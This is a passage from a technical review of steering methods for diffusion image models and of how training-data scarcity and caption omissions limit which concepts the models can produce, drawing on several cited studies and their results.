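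Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, fit a map of this kind, ωx + β, to each activation separately. They sort the values from plain prompts and the values from prompts with the concept, pair them in order, and fit a straight line to the pairs. Their method, AcT, works through the layers in sequence, because a change in one layer alters what the next one receives. The user chooses a strength λ between 0 and 1:

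x′ = (1 − λ)x + λ(ωx + β)

AcT was tested on six styles by adding style descriptions to 2,048 captions of ordinary photographs and then steering on 512 other captions. In a four-step version of SDXL, the share of pictures that a classifier recognised as having the style rose from about 12% to about 95%. The pictures kept about 80% of their similarity to the original captions.

A later method, LinEAS, fits the maps for all layers together by minimising the sum of the differences between steered and target activations across layers (Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues, 2025, *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*). This takes longer, about 15 minutes per concept on the one-step image model DMD2. *HyperTransport* (Maiorca, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026) reduces that to a quarter of a second by training a separate network to output the maps for any description.

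HyperTransport encodes its descriptions with CLIP, a network that places text and pictures in the same space, so a user can also supply a reference picture. Steering from pictures worked less well than steering from text. Outputs scored 0.204 for similarity to the concept without steering, 0.257 when steered from a reference picture, and 0.280 when steered from text. Although a picture can select the map, HyperTransport learned all its maps from activations that text prompts produced.

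#### Features without labelled prompts

The methods so far start with a concept that someone has named. A sparse autoencoder instead breaks activations into recurring parts and leaves the naming for later. It approximates each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions:

x ≈ b + z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + …

Here b is a constant, each d is a direction, and most of the amounts z are zero. Someone then has to find out what each direction does to the picture. Once they find a direction for "smile", they can add a multiple of it to the activation, which is ordinary steering with v = d.

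Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, trained such autoencoders on what individual transformer blocks contribute during one-step generation in SDXL Turbo. They could edit a picture during generation by switching single features on and off. The same features worked without further training in four-step SDXL Turbo and in the full SDXL model. Kim and Ghadiyaram (2025), in *Concept Steerers*, trained their autoencoder on the text encoder's representations instead, which puts the intervention close to the prompt space of the shapes experiments. They train it only once, however many concepts the user later adds or removes.

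### What prompts can't supply

All these methods can only use differences that appear in activations when the model runs on prompts. If a model draws a red strawberry for "yellow strawberry", then averaging activations over yellow-strawberry prompts only averages over failures. The vector might contain a trace of "yellow" that the rest of the network didn't use, and a large α might bring it out, but nothing in the method makes that likely. Similarly, an autoencoder's dictionary won't have a direction for a concept that never appears in the activations. Rodríguez and colleagues also note that AcT is limited by the expressiveness of the samples it uses.

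One way around this is to compute a vector for "yellow" from lemons and taxis, where the model gets the colour right, and add it while the model draws a strawberry. This might produce a combination the model hasn't seen, if yellow has about the same direction for different objects. Another way is to sort the outputs by hand. Boo and colleagues did this for counting, subtracting the activations of pictures with the wrong count from those of pictures with the right count. But their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance, and sorting only works if the model sometimes succeeds.

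AcT's results on negation are only an apparent counterexample. SDXL and FLUX.1 often drew a pink elephant when the prompt said there wasn't one, and AcT made it gradually disappear as λ increased. But the maps for this shift activations from captions that mention an elephant towards those from captions that don't, and a user could have avoided the elephant by leaving it out of the prompt.

The comparisons in HyperTransport also suggest that prompt-derived steering adds little when a model follows prompts well. Maiorca and colleagues tested 158 concepts, nearly all of them styles, palettes and settings. On DMD2, steering scored higher than prompting for presence of the concept (0.280 against 0.262). On FLUX.2 [klein], a 2026 model that follows prompts better, prompting scored 0.271, HyperTransport 0.267 and LinEAS 0.269. Prompts can already produce these concepts, so the test can't rule out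 a gain from steering on harder ones.

An optimised vector doesn't have this restriction, because the target pictures supply information that a prompt would otherwise have to elicit. This doesn't show whether the vector adds knowledge to the model or only uncovers knowledge the model already has.

### Straight lines and curves

Steering with x′ = x + αv assumes that activations move along a straight line as a concept gets stronger. In *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026) tested this in FLUX.1 with concepts that pass through recognisable stages, such as hair that is straight, slightly wavy, wavy, curly or coily. They prompted for each stage from the same starting noise and recorded what one block of the network, chosen for its strong influence on these concepts, contributed at each image position. The activations for the middle stages did not fall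 on the straight line between those for the two end stages.

When steering followed a straight line, the picture tended to stay at its first stage and then jump to the last. As α increased, hair stayed straight and then suddenly became curly, and a child's face turned into an old one without passing through middle age.

Their alternative, KANSteer, replaces the line with a curve. It uses a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, which is built from learned functions of a single variable. An encoder e converts an activation into one number, its position along the concept, and a decoder γ converts a position into a point on the curve. Training makes the steps between points on the curve match the observed differences between all pairs of stages, with a penalty if the stages come out in the wrong order. To steer, KANSteer moves α further along the curve and adds the resulting displacement:

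x′ = x + γ(e(x) + α) − γ(e(x))

This reduces to x + αv when γ is a straight line, but when γ is curved, the same α adds a different vector for straight hair than for wavy hair.

Butt and colleagues compared the two on held-out seeds. Directional CLIP measures whether the picture changed in the direction the text describes, and higher is better. FID measures the difference between two collections of pictures, and lower is better.

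| Model and stages used for fitting | Directional CLIP, line | Directional CLIP, curve | FID, line | FID, curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-schnell, one denoising step, all five | 0.108 | 0.170 | 47.9 | 28.6 |
| FLUX.1-schnell, four steps, all five | 0.086 | 0.149 | 38.2 | 28.3 |
| FLUX.1-dev, all five | 0.053 | 0.110 | 46.7 | 33.8 |
| FLUX.1-schnell, first three only | 0.050 | 0.110 | 89.1 | 61.7 |

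The curve was fitted on one-step activations and reused unchanged in the other two settings, so the gain doesn't depend on a single sampling schedule. But it doesn't hold for every concept. In one-step FLUX.1-schnell, the curve scored better than the line for coily hair (0.283 against 0.139), but the line scored better for steering a tree from spring to autumn (0.155 against 0.098).

In the most demanding test, shown in the last row of the table, Butt and colleagues fitted both methods to the first three stages and then steered through all five. Although fitted only to straight through wavy hair, the curve still produced curly and coily hair, while the line overshot and produced distorted pictures. The curve's directional CLIP was about as good as that of a line fitted to all five stages, but its FID was worse, at 61.7 against 47.9. These scores are averages over all five stages, so they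 may be worse for the two stages left out of the fitting.

This is unseen only in the fit, however, because FLUX.1 can already draw coily hair from a prompt. Butt and colleagues used pictures made from prompts as the reference collection for FID, so a low FID means that steering gives results similar to prompting. KANSteer makes the path between known stages smoother, but the experiment doesn't show that it can reach anything that prompts cannot.

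#### How strongly the paths bend

Butt and colleagues measure the bend with a residual norm, which is 0 if the change to a middle stage lies along the line between the end stages and 1 if it is at right angles to that line. The values are above 0.4 for every concept and usually above 0.7. They conclude that at best 30% of the change lies along the line, but that doesn't follow if the measure is a ratio of lengths, as its name suggests. In that case, a residual of 0.7 means that √(1 − 0.7²) = 0.71 of the length lies along the line, or 51% of the squared length. If it is instead a ratio of squared lengths, "at best" is still too strong, because some values are only slightly above 0.4.

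Two other results also suggest that the paths bend, but that using a curve corrects only part of the straight line's error. For hair curliness, the concept whose path bends most, a straight line captures about 75% of the variation in the learned curve. In one-step FLUX.1-schnell, the curve fails to explain 47% of the variation in how activations change between stages, compared with 62% for the line.

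### Strength and picture quality

Steering can control how strongly a concept appears, which prompts mostly can't. Cheng and colleagues found that asking for 30% colour saturation in a prompt barely changed the picture's saturation, and Maiorca and colleagues found the same for styles. Maiorca's group compared steering at λ = 0.25 with prompts ending in "25%" and the style's name, and did the same for other amounts. The table gives the average similarity between picture and style on DMD2, where unsteered pictures score 0.196.

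| Requested amount | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.281 | 0.289 | 0.289 | 0.286 | 0.294 |
| Steering | 0.196 | 0.202 | 0.225 | 0.263 | 0.307 |

A prompt for 0% of a style brought out nearly as much of it as a prompt for 100%, because naming the style was enough to produce it. Steering produced the amounts in the right order, but λ isn't a true percentage, because the first quarter of its range accounts for about 5% of the total increase and the last quarter for about 40%. This resembles the hold and jump in FLUX.1, but is milder.

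Wu and Summa report similar behaviour for SteeringDiffusion. In all four painting styles they tried on Stable Diffusion 1.5, raising s always increased the average similarity to the style and reduced the similarity to the unsteered picture. For Art Nouveau, the style score was 0.0125 at s = 0.5, 0.0240 at s = 1 and 0.0449 at s = 1.5, so raising s from 1 to 1.5 increased the score by nearly twice as much as raising it from 0.5 to 1.

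Wu and Summa compared steering with LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. When both methods preserved the original picture equally well (a similarity of about 0.93), steering had a style score of 0.0240 and LoRA 0.0170. Turning LoRA up to 1.5 times its normal strength made the style weaker again. Wu and Summa limit their claim to style. They didn't test whether s gives smooth control over objects or layout, and they used automatic scores without human judges.

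Stronger steering also changes more of the original picture. On SDXL, raising s from 0.5 to 1.5 for ukiyo-e, the style of Japanese woodblock prints, increased the style score from 0.017 to 0.049. Similarity to the unsteered picture fell from 0.846 to 0.698, and the match with the prompt fell from 0.288 to 0.265. Maiorca and colleagues describe an extreme case, in which steering a house too far towards "lush" can hide the building behind plants.

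How much is lost depends on the method as well as the strength. Maiorca and colleagues compared several methods on DMD2, all at full strength:

| Method | Match with the original prompt | Match with the added concept |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.467 | 0.204 |
| Prompting | 0.446 | 0.262 |
| Mean difference | 0.285 | 0.275 |
| AcT | 0.355 | 0.322 |
| LinEAS | 0.431 | 0.278 |
| HyperTransport | 0.416 | 0.280 |

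The mean difference added about as much of the concept as LinEAS did but lost far more of the original content. Its score of 0.285 isn't far above the 0.204 that unsteered pictures get for a concept that wasn't requested. AcT brought out the concept most strongly but also lost a substantial amount of content. The mean difference might have done better at a lower α, since its strength has no natural maximum.

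Human judges also noticed the loss, rating 57.7% of prompted DMD2 pictures faithful to the original prompt but only 43.7% of those steered with HyperTransport. They compared prompted and steered pictures from DMD2 and a second model. When both pictures in a pair were faithful, the judges preferred the steered one for showing the concept in 30 of 41 decisions. This sample is small, and they expressed no preference in over half of all their comparisons.

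Steering can also alter concepts it was not meant to change. *MidSteer* (2026) tested a mean-difference vector for turning horses into motorcycles. The vector worked on prompts for horses but failed on prompts that already asked for a motorcycle. It also altered cows and noticeably changed pictures of dogs. These side effects limit which targets steering can reach, because every concept in the target has to be right. If the target is a red triangle behind a green square, a vector that turns the triangle red but spoils the square has not reached it.

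## How many training images does a concept need before it can be reached?

In the small shapes model, a concept has to appear in about 1% of the training pictures, or roughly 540 of 54,000, to be reachable. Below that level, reachability falls quickly, though less for steering than for prompting. The 1% figure doesn't apply to large models. Stable Diffusion needs only a few hundred pictures, a tiny fraction of its training data, to imitate a person's face or an artist's style.

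### One scarce concept among the shapes

Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues took "a red triangle behind a green square" as their target and made one of its four concepts scarce at a time. In each of four series of datasets, they removed more and more of the pictures containing one concept: a red shape at the back, a triangle at the back, a green shape in front, or a square in front. They trained models on each dataset and tried to produce the target by prompting and by steering from the same prompt, either in prompt space or at the bottleneck.

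In the balanced dataset, each of the four concepts appears in 18,000 pictures, a third of the total. Reachability declined slowly as that number fell, until the concept was in about 1% of the pictures, then dropped rapidly. Removing the first 97% of the pictures with a red shape at the back therefore reduced reachability much less than removing the last 3%. If the remaining 540 pictures are spread evenly over the 18 combinations with red at the back, only about 30 show the exact target.

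The drop came at about the same number of training images for all four concepts. Below that number, steering worked better than prompting, and the advantage of prompt-space steering was clearest for the two shapes, the square in front and the triangle at the back. Steering at the bottleneck depended more on the starting prompt than prompt-space steering did.

The celebrity faces gave a similar curve. The target was a man wearing a hat, and the scarce concept was "wearing a hat", which appears in 8,000 of the 16,000 balanced photographs. Reachability again fell sharply below about 1%, or 160 photographs. The comparison with prompting slightly favors steering, because the steering curve shows whichever of the two steering methods did better.

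### A fixed share or a fixed number

Neither experiment can show whether a concept needs a certain number of training images or a certain share of them. The total number of images stays the same throughout each experiment, so halving the number that contain a concept also halves their share.

The share of training pictures that contain a concept may matter because training minimises an average error over all pictures. A concept in 1% of them contributes only about 1% of that average, so learning it reduces the error very little. The number of such pictures may also matter, because the network needs enough different examples to learn what all the red shapes at the back have in common.

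The threshold seems to be a fixed share of the training images rather than a fixed number, since 1% fits both experiments, while the numbers are 540 for shapes and 160 for faces. However, 1% is only an approximate reading of each curve. If the true thresholds were 0.5% for shapes and 1.5% for faces, the numbers would be 270 and 240, and a fixed number would fit well. The experiments also differ in how often they repeat each image. Training makes 400 passes through the data for faces and 70 for shapes, so models at the threshold see pictures with the scarce concept about 64,000 times for faces and 38,000 times for shapes.

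A direct test would repeat the shapes experiment with 540,000 training pictures. If reachability depends on the concept's share of the training set, it should collapse when fewer than about 5,400 pictures show the concept. If it depends on the absolute number of pictures showing the concept, it should collapse below about 540.

Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026) came close to this test in *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?* They trained models on computer-rendered scenes of coloured balls and cubes, keeping the proportions the same while the dataset grew from 2,000 to 100,000 pictures. In the simplest scenes, the models got colours and relative positions right more than 90% of the time at every dataset size, even when the proportions were very uneven. Accuracy at counting from one to ten was nearly perfect with 2,000 pictures, but fell sharply with 10,000 and 50,000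 before recovering with 100,000.

In the evenly balanced version, each count makes up 10% of the pictures at every dataset size, so its share can't explain these changes. A simple minimum number can't either, because 200 pictures per count were enough, 1,000 were not, and 10,000 were enough again. Jeong and colleagues found that the models had almost completely memorised the smallest datasets. At 1,000 pictures per count, or 10,000 in total, there were too many to memorise but too few to learn how to count.

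The number of pictures a model needs also depends on what else varies in them. When Jeong and colleagues added more objects to the scenes for colour and position, accuracy at 10,000 pictures fell there too. When they placed the objects for counting on a grid, accuracy rose at every dataset size. They conclude that scene complexity matters more than imbalance between concepts. This contradicts the 1% threshold only if their rarest classes were well below 1% of the data, because the shapes model also tolerated a great deal of imbalance above that level.

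There is also a theoretical reason to expect some concepts to need more training images than others. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) studies data built from nested rules, in which small parts form larger parts. Diffusion models learn this structure level by level, and the number of examples they need grows polynomially with the size of the data, rather than exponentially as in more general results. A concept that depends on how several parts fit together should therefore need more images than one visible in a small patch, such as a colour.

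### No training pictures at all

When every picture of the scarce concept was removed from the training set, the target put that concept in a position where the model had never seen it. Prompting failed to produce the target, but steering sometimes succeeded. The best result was for squares in front, where steering in prompt space produced the target in more than half of the pictures, although the model had never trained on a picture with a square in front.

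The model had seen about 18,000 squares at the back, all partly covered, so drawing a complete one took more than moving a familiar object. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that it pieces the full shape together from many partial views.

They also report cases in which all three methods stayed near zero. They found no substantial difference between moving concepts from front to back and from back to front, so the direction of the move doesn't explain why some cases work. They tested only four concepts, so it's hard to predict which others could be reached.

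The comparison with prompting isn't quite even, because the pictures used to find the steering vector included squares in front, which were missing from the model's training data.

Leaving a whole combination out of the training images reduced reachability far less than leaving out one of its concepts in the required position. For three other targets, including a red circle behind a blue triangle, Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues removed only the images that showed the exact target. Reachability generally stayed high, and prompting did best. The model can generate a combination it never saw in training if it saw each concept in the right position in other images. But Jeong and colleagues found that accuracy on unseen combinations falls as more combinations are left out.

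### Whether the drop is a phase transition

Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues call the drop a "phase transition" in their abstract and "phase transition-like" in their results. The second description is safer.

In physics, a phase transition is an abrupt change in a system's state as some condition varies, as when ice melts at 0°C. Formally, it occurs at a critical point where the free energy (a quantity that determines the system's equilibrium state) or one of its derivatives stops being smooth. This can happen only in an infinitely large system. In a finite one the change is slightly gradual, so physicists check that it becomes sharper in larger systems.

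The equivalent test here would be to repeat the scarcity experiment with larger datasets and networks. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues used only one network size, and one dataset size for the shapes, so we can't tell from their curves whether the drop sharpens with scale. The face experiments can't settle this either, because they change the subject as well as the dataset size.

A steep drop can also come from a curve with no threshold in it. Suppose reachability followed the made-up formula n/(n + 200), where n is the number of pictures with the concept:

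| Pictures with the concept | Share of 54,000 | Reachability under the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 18,000 | 33% | 0.99 |
| 5,400 | 10% | 0.96 |
| 540 | 1% | 0.73 |
| 54 | 0.1% | 0.21 |
| 0 | 0% | 0 |

Each additional image helps slightly less than the one before, with no abrupt change at 1%. But on a graph running from 0% to 33%, the curve would look as if it rose sharply near 0% and then flattened. The real curves may be steeper than this one, but showing that would take many measurements between 0% and 2%.

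Sudden changes can also appear when success requires several abilities at once. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023) illustrates this with a toy model. If a network has a chance p of learning each of n abilities at every training step, the probability that it has all of them after t steps is

P = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

With p = 0.01, the chance of having one particular ability rises from 63% to 95% between steps 100 and 300, while the chance of having all four rises from 16% to 82%. The combination therefore seems to arrive suddenly even though each ability develops gradually. But this probably explains little of the drop for the shapes, because only one of the four concepts has few training pictures.

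Each point on the scarcity curve comes from separately trained models, so no single model goes through a transition. This is different from a model suddenly acquiring an ability during training, or a picture's content suddenly becoming fixed during denoising.

### Beakers in Stable Diffusion

Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues also studied a concept that is rare in a large model's training data. Stable Diffusion 1.5 often fails to draw a beaker when prompted for one. Much of its training data came from LAION-2B-en, a collection of 2.3 billion captioned pictures. The word "beaker" occurs in about 52,000 of those captions, or about 0.002%, whereas 1% would be 23 million.

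Stable Diffusion draws a beaker with some random seeds, which it should hardly ever do if every model needed a concept in 1% of its training pictures. But if every model needed only about 540 pictures, the threshold for shapes, beakers should be easy, because the 52,000 beaker pictures are almost 100 times that many.

Part of the explanation may be that counting captions overstates the number of pictures of laboratory beakers, since "beaker" can also mean a drinking cup and a caption may mention something that isn't in the picture. Laboratory beakers also vary in form and setting, which probably raises the number of examples a model needs. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the low share is the cause, but they didn't vary the number of beakers in the training data.

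They then compared prompting with steering towards beakers on the same random seeds. With steering, some pictures that had shown something unrelated showed a beaker, and pictures that already had one changed little. The steered pictures tended to have the expected features, such as a clear cylinder with measurement marks and liquid inside. But these are examples, without a score for how often either method worked, so they can't be compared with the curves for shapes and faces.

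The caption count comes from *Generating images of rare concepts using pre-trained diffusion models* (2023), which sorts object classes by how often their names occur in LAION-2B. Classes with fewer than 10,000 occurrences count as rare and those with more than a million as common, so beakers fall in between. The paper's method, SeedSelect, looks for better starting noise instead of changing activations, and it improved accuracy for rare, intermediate and common classes. Even for common concepts, then, prompts with ordinary starting noise produce less accurate images than the model can make, so scarcity can't be the only reason prompts fail.

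### Thresholds for faces and artists' styles

In *How Many Images Does It Take?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed estimate for large models of how many pictures of a person, or of an artist's work, a model must be trained on before it can produce a recognisable imitation. The ideal experiment would train many models with different numbers of pictures of the same person, but they estimate that this could cost about $10 million, so they compared different people and artists within the same trained model.

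They chose 400 names for each of four groups and estimated how many training pictures showed each person or style. On average, only 60% of the pictures whose captions mentioned a concept contained it, so they checked the pictures with a classifier. They then generated 1,000 pictures per name, measured their similarity to the most similar real ones, and sorted the names by number of training pictures. An algorithm searched for the first point in this sequence where the average similarity changed markedly.

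| Model | Training pictures | Celebrities | Politicians | Classical artists | Modern artists | Celebrity threshold per million training pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent diffusion model | 400 million | 626 | 449 | 416 | 412 | 1.57 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | 2.3 billion | 399 | 284 | 304 | 208 | 0.17 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2.3 billion | 371 | 302 | 302 | 212 | 0.16 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 5.85 billion | 617 | 385 | 330 | 292 | 0.11 |

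These results are strong evidence that the threshold isn't a fixed share of the training data. The last model's training set is almost 15 times the size of the first one's, yet the thresholds for celebrities are almost the same, at 626 and 617 pictures. The models also differ in other ways, such as their text encoders, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of dataset size. But if the threshold were a fixed share, those differences would have to cancel out an almost 15-fold increase in it.

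The individual numbers are less certain. For celebrities in Stable Diffusion 1.1, repeating the calculation on random subsets of names gave a spread of about 85 images around the estimate of 399. The algorithm assumes that similarity jumps at some point, so it could report a change even if similarity rose steadily. It also places the threshold at the first change, so models may still imitate people unreliably just above it.

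Verma and colleagues tested the estimates in two ways. Fifteen people rated generated pictures of 40 celebrities, and their judgements of whether the imitation succeeded agreed with the threshold for 82.5% of the celebrities. The team also fine-tuned a model on concepts it had never seen, and it needed about 250 pictures of each, close to the 234 estimated from the original training data. Steering towards beakers used a similar number, 200, so a user with enough pictures for steering may also have enough for fine-tuning.

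The exceptions show why it's hard to count pictures of a concept. The model imitated the actor Thandiwe Newton well despite an apparent count of only 172 pictures, but another 12,177 turned up under the name Thandie Newton. It imitated Cacee Cobb poorly even though 706 pictures showed her, because only six showed her alone. Politicians appear alone about twice as often as celebrities, and Verma and colleagues suggest this is why politicians' thresholds are lower. A model seems to learn more from clear pictures than from crowded ones, but the method counts every picture equally.

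### Improvement without a threshold

Studies that average over many kinds of concept find a steadier improvement. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) compared how often concepts appear in the training data with the performance of 24 text-to-image models. Performance rose by about the same amount each time the number of pictures with a concept grew tenfold, so going from 1,000 pictures to 10,000 helped about as much as going from 10,000 to 100,000.

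Udandarao and colleagues' main graph for image models uses scores for visual appeal, and a picture can be attractive without showing the requested object. They report similar trends for human ratings and for automatic measures of how well pictures match their prompts, so the pattern doesn't depend entirely on appeal.

The average can rise steadily with each tenfold increase in training images even if each concept becomes reachable abruptly, at its own threshold. Suppose the thresholds range from 100 to 100,000 images and are evenly spread on a logarithmic scale. A third of concepts would then be reachable with 1,000 images, two thirds with 10,000 and all of them with 100,000.

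Two studies from 2025 also link rarity to failure. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* compared how strongly visual features appear in natural and generated pictures. Across four models, the mismatch tended to be larger for features that are rare in natural pictures. This is a correlation, and rare features may also be harder to draw for other reasons.

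*Imbalance in Balance* (2025) tested whether models could combine concepts, using pairs of nouns that occurred about equally often in a dataset and five captions for each pair. The models succeeded more often with pairs of common nouns than with pairs of rare ones. The paper calls rare concepts that are hard to combine "inert". A few hundred training images may therefore be enough for a model to draw a face when it appears alone, but not when the prompt also includes another rare concept.

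## What happens when training captions leave a concept out?

If no training caption mentions a concept, neither prompting nor steering produces it reliably, even when thousands of training pictures show it. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues introduced three faults into their training data, and steering did least to overcome this one. But other researchers have steered face models trained without captions, so the missing words can't fully explain the failure.

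### Words removed from the shapes captions

A caption is underspecified when it omits something visible in its picture. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues kept the balanced set of pictures of shapes but deleted words from every caption. They trained new models on each version of the captions and tried to produce ten randomly chosen combinations of colours and shapes. For each version, the table shows the caption for a red triangle behind a green square, and how often a model would draw the full target if it got the named parts right and guessed the rest.

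| Left out of every caption | Remaining caption | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Back colour | a triangle behind a green square | 1/2 |
| Back shape | a red shape behind a green square | 1/3 |
| Front colour | a red triangle behind a square | 1/2 |
| Front shape | a red triangle behind a green shape | 1/3 |
| Back colour and back shape | a green square | 1/6 |
| Everything except the front shape | a square | 1/18 |
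| Everything | (empty) | 1/54 |

The probability for an unnamed colour is 1/2 rather than 1/3 because the two shapes always differ in colour. If the front shape is green, the back shape can only be red or blue. A caption that names only the front shape leaves six possible colour pairs and three possible back shapes, or 18 combinations.

The prompts described the target in full, including the words missing from the training captions. For steering, the starting prompt used only wording like that in the captions, and the target pictures supplied the rest. Starting from the full description instead made almost no difference.

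Both kinds of steering did better than prompting at every level of caption detail, and steering in prompt space did best. But average accuracy fell below 0.30 once the captions named fewer than two of the four factors. The models usually drew the named concepts correctly and got the others wrong. With prompting, accuracy on the unnamed concepts was close to chance. Steering produced the full target more often than prompting did, but their scores stayed close.

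A score below 0.30 can still be better than chance. Guessing would give 0.06 when the captions name only the front shape and 0.02 when they are empty, so a score of 0.2 would be several times better. Steering may therefore have had some effect on the unnamed concepts, though one too weak to rely on.

These models can draw a red triangle at the back, but they don't do so on request. If the captions leave out only the back colour, about half the pictures should still have the right colour, and a user who generates five has a 97% chance of getting at least one that does. If the captions name only the front shape, a user must generate 53 pictures for a 95% chance that at least one matches the full target.

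### Missing words compared with missing pictures

Steering worked better for some concepts that were missing from the training pictures altogether. In the scarcity experiment, it often produced a square in front even though no training picture had one. Here, a third of the training pictures have a red shape at the back, but steering can't reliably produce one when the captions leave out the back colour and most of the other factors.

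The difference probably depends on which features the network learned to take from the text. In the scarcity experiment, every caption named a front shape, so the network learned to use the text to control the front shape, and a steering vector could push that existing control towards "square". When no caption names the back colour, the text never helps the network estimate the noise in the back shape, so training doesn't link the text to that colour. The network can still learn to recognise the colour in the noisy picture and continue with it, so the random starting noise largely determines whether the back shape is red or blue.

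On this account, steering in prompt space should fail because the vector enters through connections that never carried information about the back colour. The bottleneck might still contain that information, since the network has to distinguish red from blue to remove the noise. But the U-Net's shortcut connections can carry colour past the bottleneck, and if they do, a vector added at the bottleneck would have little effect on colour. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues didn't test which activations contain the missing concepts, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

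### Hats, gender and people walking left

Prompting and steering failed even more clearly in the face experiment. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues changed captions such as "a woman wearing a hat" to "a person wearing a hat", "a woman" or an empty caption. Both methods produced the target about 50% of the time when the captions left out one attribute, and about 25% when they left out both. Random guessing would give the same rates, because each attribute has two values and the pictures are balanced.

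The short optimisation run of only 11 steps can't be the only problem with these steering vectors. With complete captions, 11 steps were enough for steering in prompt space to change a woman with a hat into a man without one about as reliably as a prompt for the man did. However, an unnamed attribute might need a stronger vector than a named one.

The prompt chosen for a large model was "an image of a person walking left". Only 431 of the LAION-2B-en captions contain "walking left", and 585 contain "walking right". Over 3.45 million contain "walking", about 8,000 times as many as contain "walking left". Pictures of people walking left are presumably common, but the captions rarely give the direction.

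Steering with a vector optimised on 200 pictures of people walking left often had little effect. Some people turned left, as intended, but a few turned right. The vector may have disturbed the picture without controlling direction, so that any change of direction was partly due to chance.

This is weaker evidence than the shapes experiment. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues compared 50 pictures with and without steering but didn't report a success rate, and they ran the optimisation for only 13 steps. "Walking left" is a rare phrase as well as a detail that captions omit, so both problems may contribute to the failure.

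### Captions that omit a colour some of the time

Real captions usually mention a concept some of the time, but tend to leave it out when it seems obvious, as with the colour of a red strawberry. Park and colleagues designed an experiment to study this kind of omission.

Their pictures each show a single object in one of two colours and one of two shapes. The model trains on three of the four combinations (red circles, blue circles and red triangles), and the test is whether it can draw the fourth, a blue triangle. Its instructions are lists of numbers instead of sentences, with the colour given as amounts of red, green and blue.

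Park and colleagues then hid the word "red" from some of the red triangles' descriptions. With nothing hidden, the model learned to draw blue triangles. The more often they hid the word, the longer this took, and the request for a blue triangle began to produce purple triangles and eventually red ones. They describe the drift with a simple function that the model is assumed to minimise during training:

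L = ((1 − sα) − z_1)² + (1 − z_2)²

Here z_1 is the colour of the generated object, from 0 for red to 1 for blue, and z_2 is its shape, from 0 for a circle to 1 for a triangle. The percentage of masked descriptions is α, and s is 0.01. L is smallest when z_2 = 1 and z_1 = 1 − 0.01α, which gives a blue triangle with no masking, a purple one (z_1 = 0.5) at 50% masking, and a red one at 100%. The formula reproduces the drift but doesn't explain it, because Park and colleagues assumed that the colour shifts in proportion to the masking.

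At 50% masking, an exaggerated request could still produce the right colour. If the usual values for blue are (0.4, 0.4, 0.6), the exaggerated request might be (0.2, 0.2, 0.8). Park and colleagues call this over-prompting. It reached 100% accuracy after about 1,000 training steps, while ordinary requests still failed in three of five runs after 2,000. The comparison slightly favours over-prompting because they reported the best of five strengths, including the ordinary one, but that can't account for so large a gap.

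Over-prompting is close to steering in prompt space, since it feeds the network values that no ordinary prompt would contain. It worked, while steering failed in the shapes experiment, probably because the masking was only partial. Half the red triangles and all the circles still had their colour in the description, so the network had learned to use the described colour and needed only a stronger signal for triangles. In the shapes experiment, no caption gave the missing colour, so there was no learned response to strengthen.

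The two experiments also differ in what the pictures contain. All the triangles in Park and colleagues' training data were red, so a caption with only the word "triangle" always accompanied a red one. That explains why their model tended to produce red, while the shapes models, which were trained on both colours equally often, produced either colour more or less at random. Complete masking in Park and colleagues' design therefore combines a missing word with a colour and a shape that always occur together.

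### Steering models that never had captions

Diffusion models can organise their internal representations without captions. Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022), in *Diffusion Models already have a Semantic Latent Space*, edited the output of frozen models of faces, dogs, churches and bedrooms by changing activations at the bottleneck, known as the h-space. These models had trained only on images, and text was used only afterwards, when CLIP guided the search for a change that matched a description. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues' conclusion that captions have a central role in organising a model's internal representations therefore can't hold for every model.

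The closest comparison is *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues, 2023), which used a face model trained on CelebA, the source of the photographs in the caption experiment. Haas and colleagues generated random faces, recorded the bottleneck activations, and found the directions in which the activations varied most. Several of these directions corresponded to pose, smile, gender and age, although neither the model nor the search used labels. Random directions of the same length barely changed the picture, and longer ones only damaged it.

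Haas and colleagues found a direction for a chosen attribute by scoring the generated faces with a classifier and taking the difference between the average activations of the highest- and lowest-scoring faces. This is the mean-difference method, but with sorted images instead of contrasting prompts. Adding a multiple of the difference to a new face's activations changed the attribute.

The attributes included hats and gender, the same two that steering couldn't control in the caption experiment. At first, the hat direction raised CLIP's score for a hat by 0.41 but changed its score for gender by 0.66. After Haas and colleagues removed the part of the direction that overlapped with the other attributes, the change was 0.44 for hats and 0.02 for gender. These figures are average changes in a score, not the share of faces with a hat, so they can't be compared directly with the 50% and 25%. They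 still show that a model trained without captions can have a usable direction for hats.

### Possible reasons for the disagreement

#### One vector for all denoising steps

Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues add a constant vector, which might suit some denoising steps and not others. *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (2023) says that Kwon's group instead uses a different offset for each step, and *GeoNaviDiff* (2026) says that the group applies these offsets only early in denoising.

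However, several results suggest that the same vector can work at every step. Haas and colleagues also computed directions for single faces, such as one that closes the eyes, and found that a direction computed at one step had meaningful effects when applied at all steps. Kwon and colleagues list consistency across steps as a property of the h-space. *Decoding Diffusion* (2024) also accepts that a carefully trained vector can stay consistent, though it describes activations sampled directly from the h-space as noisy.

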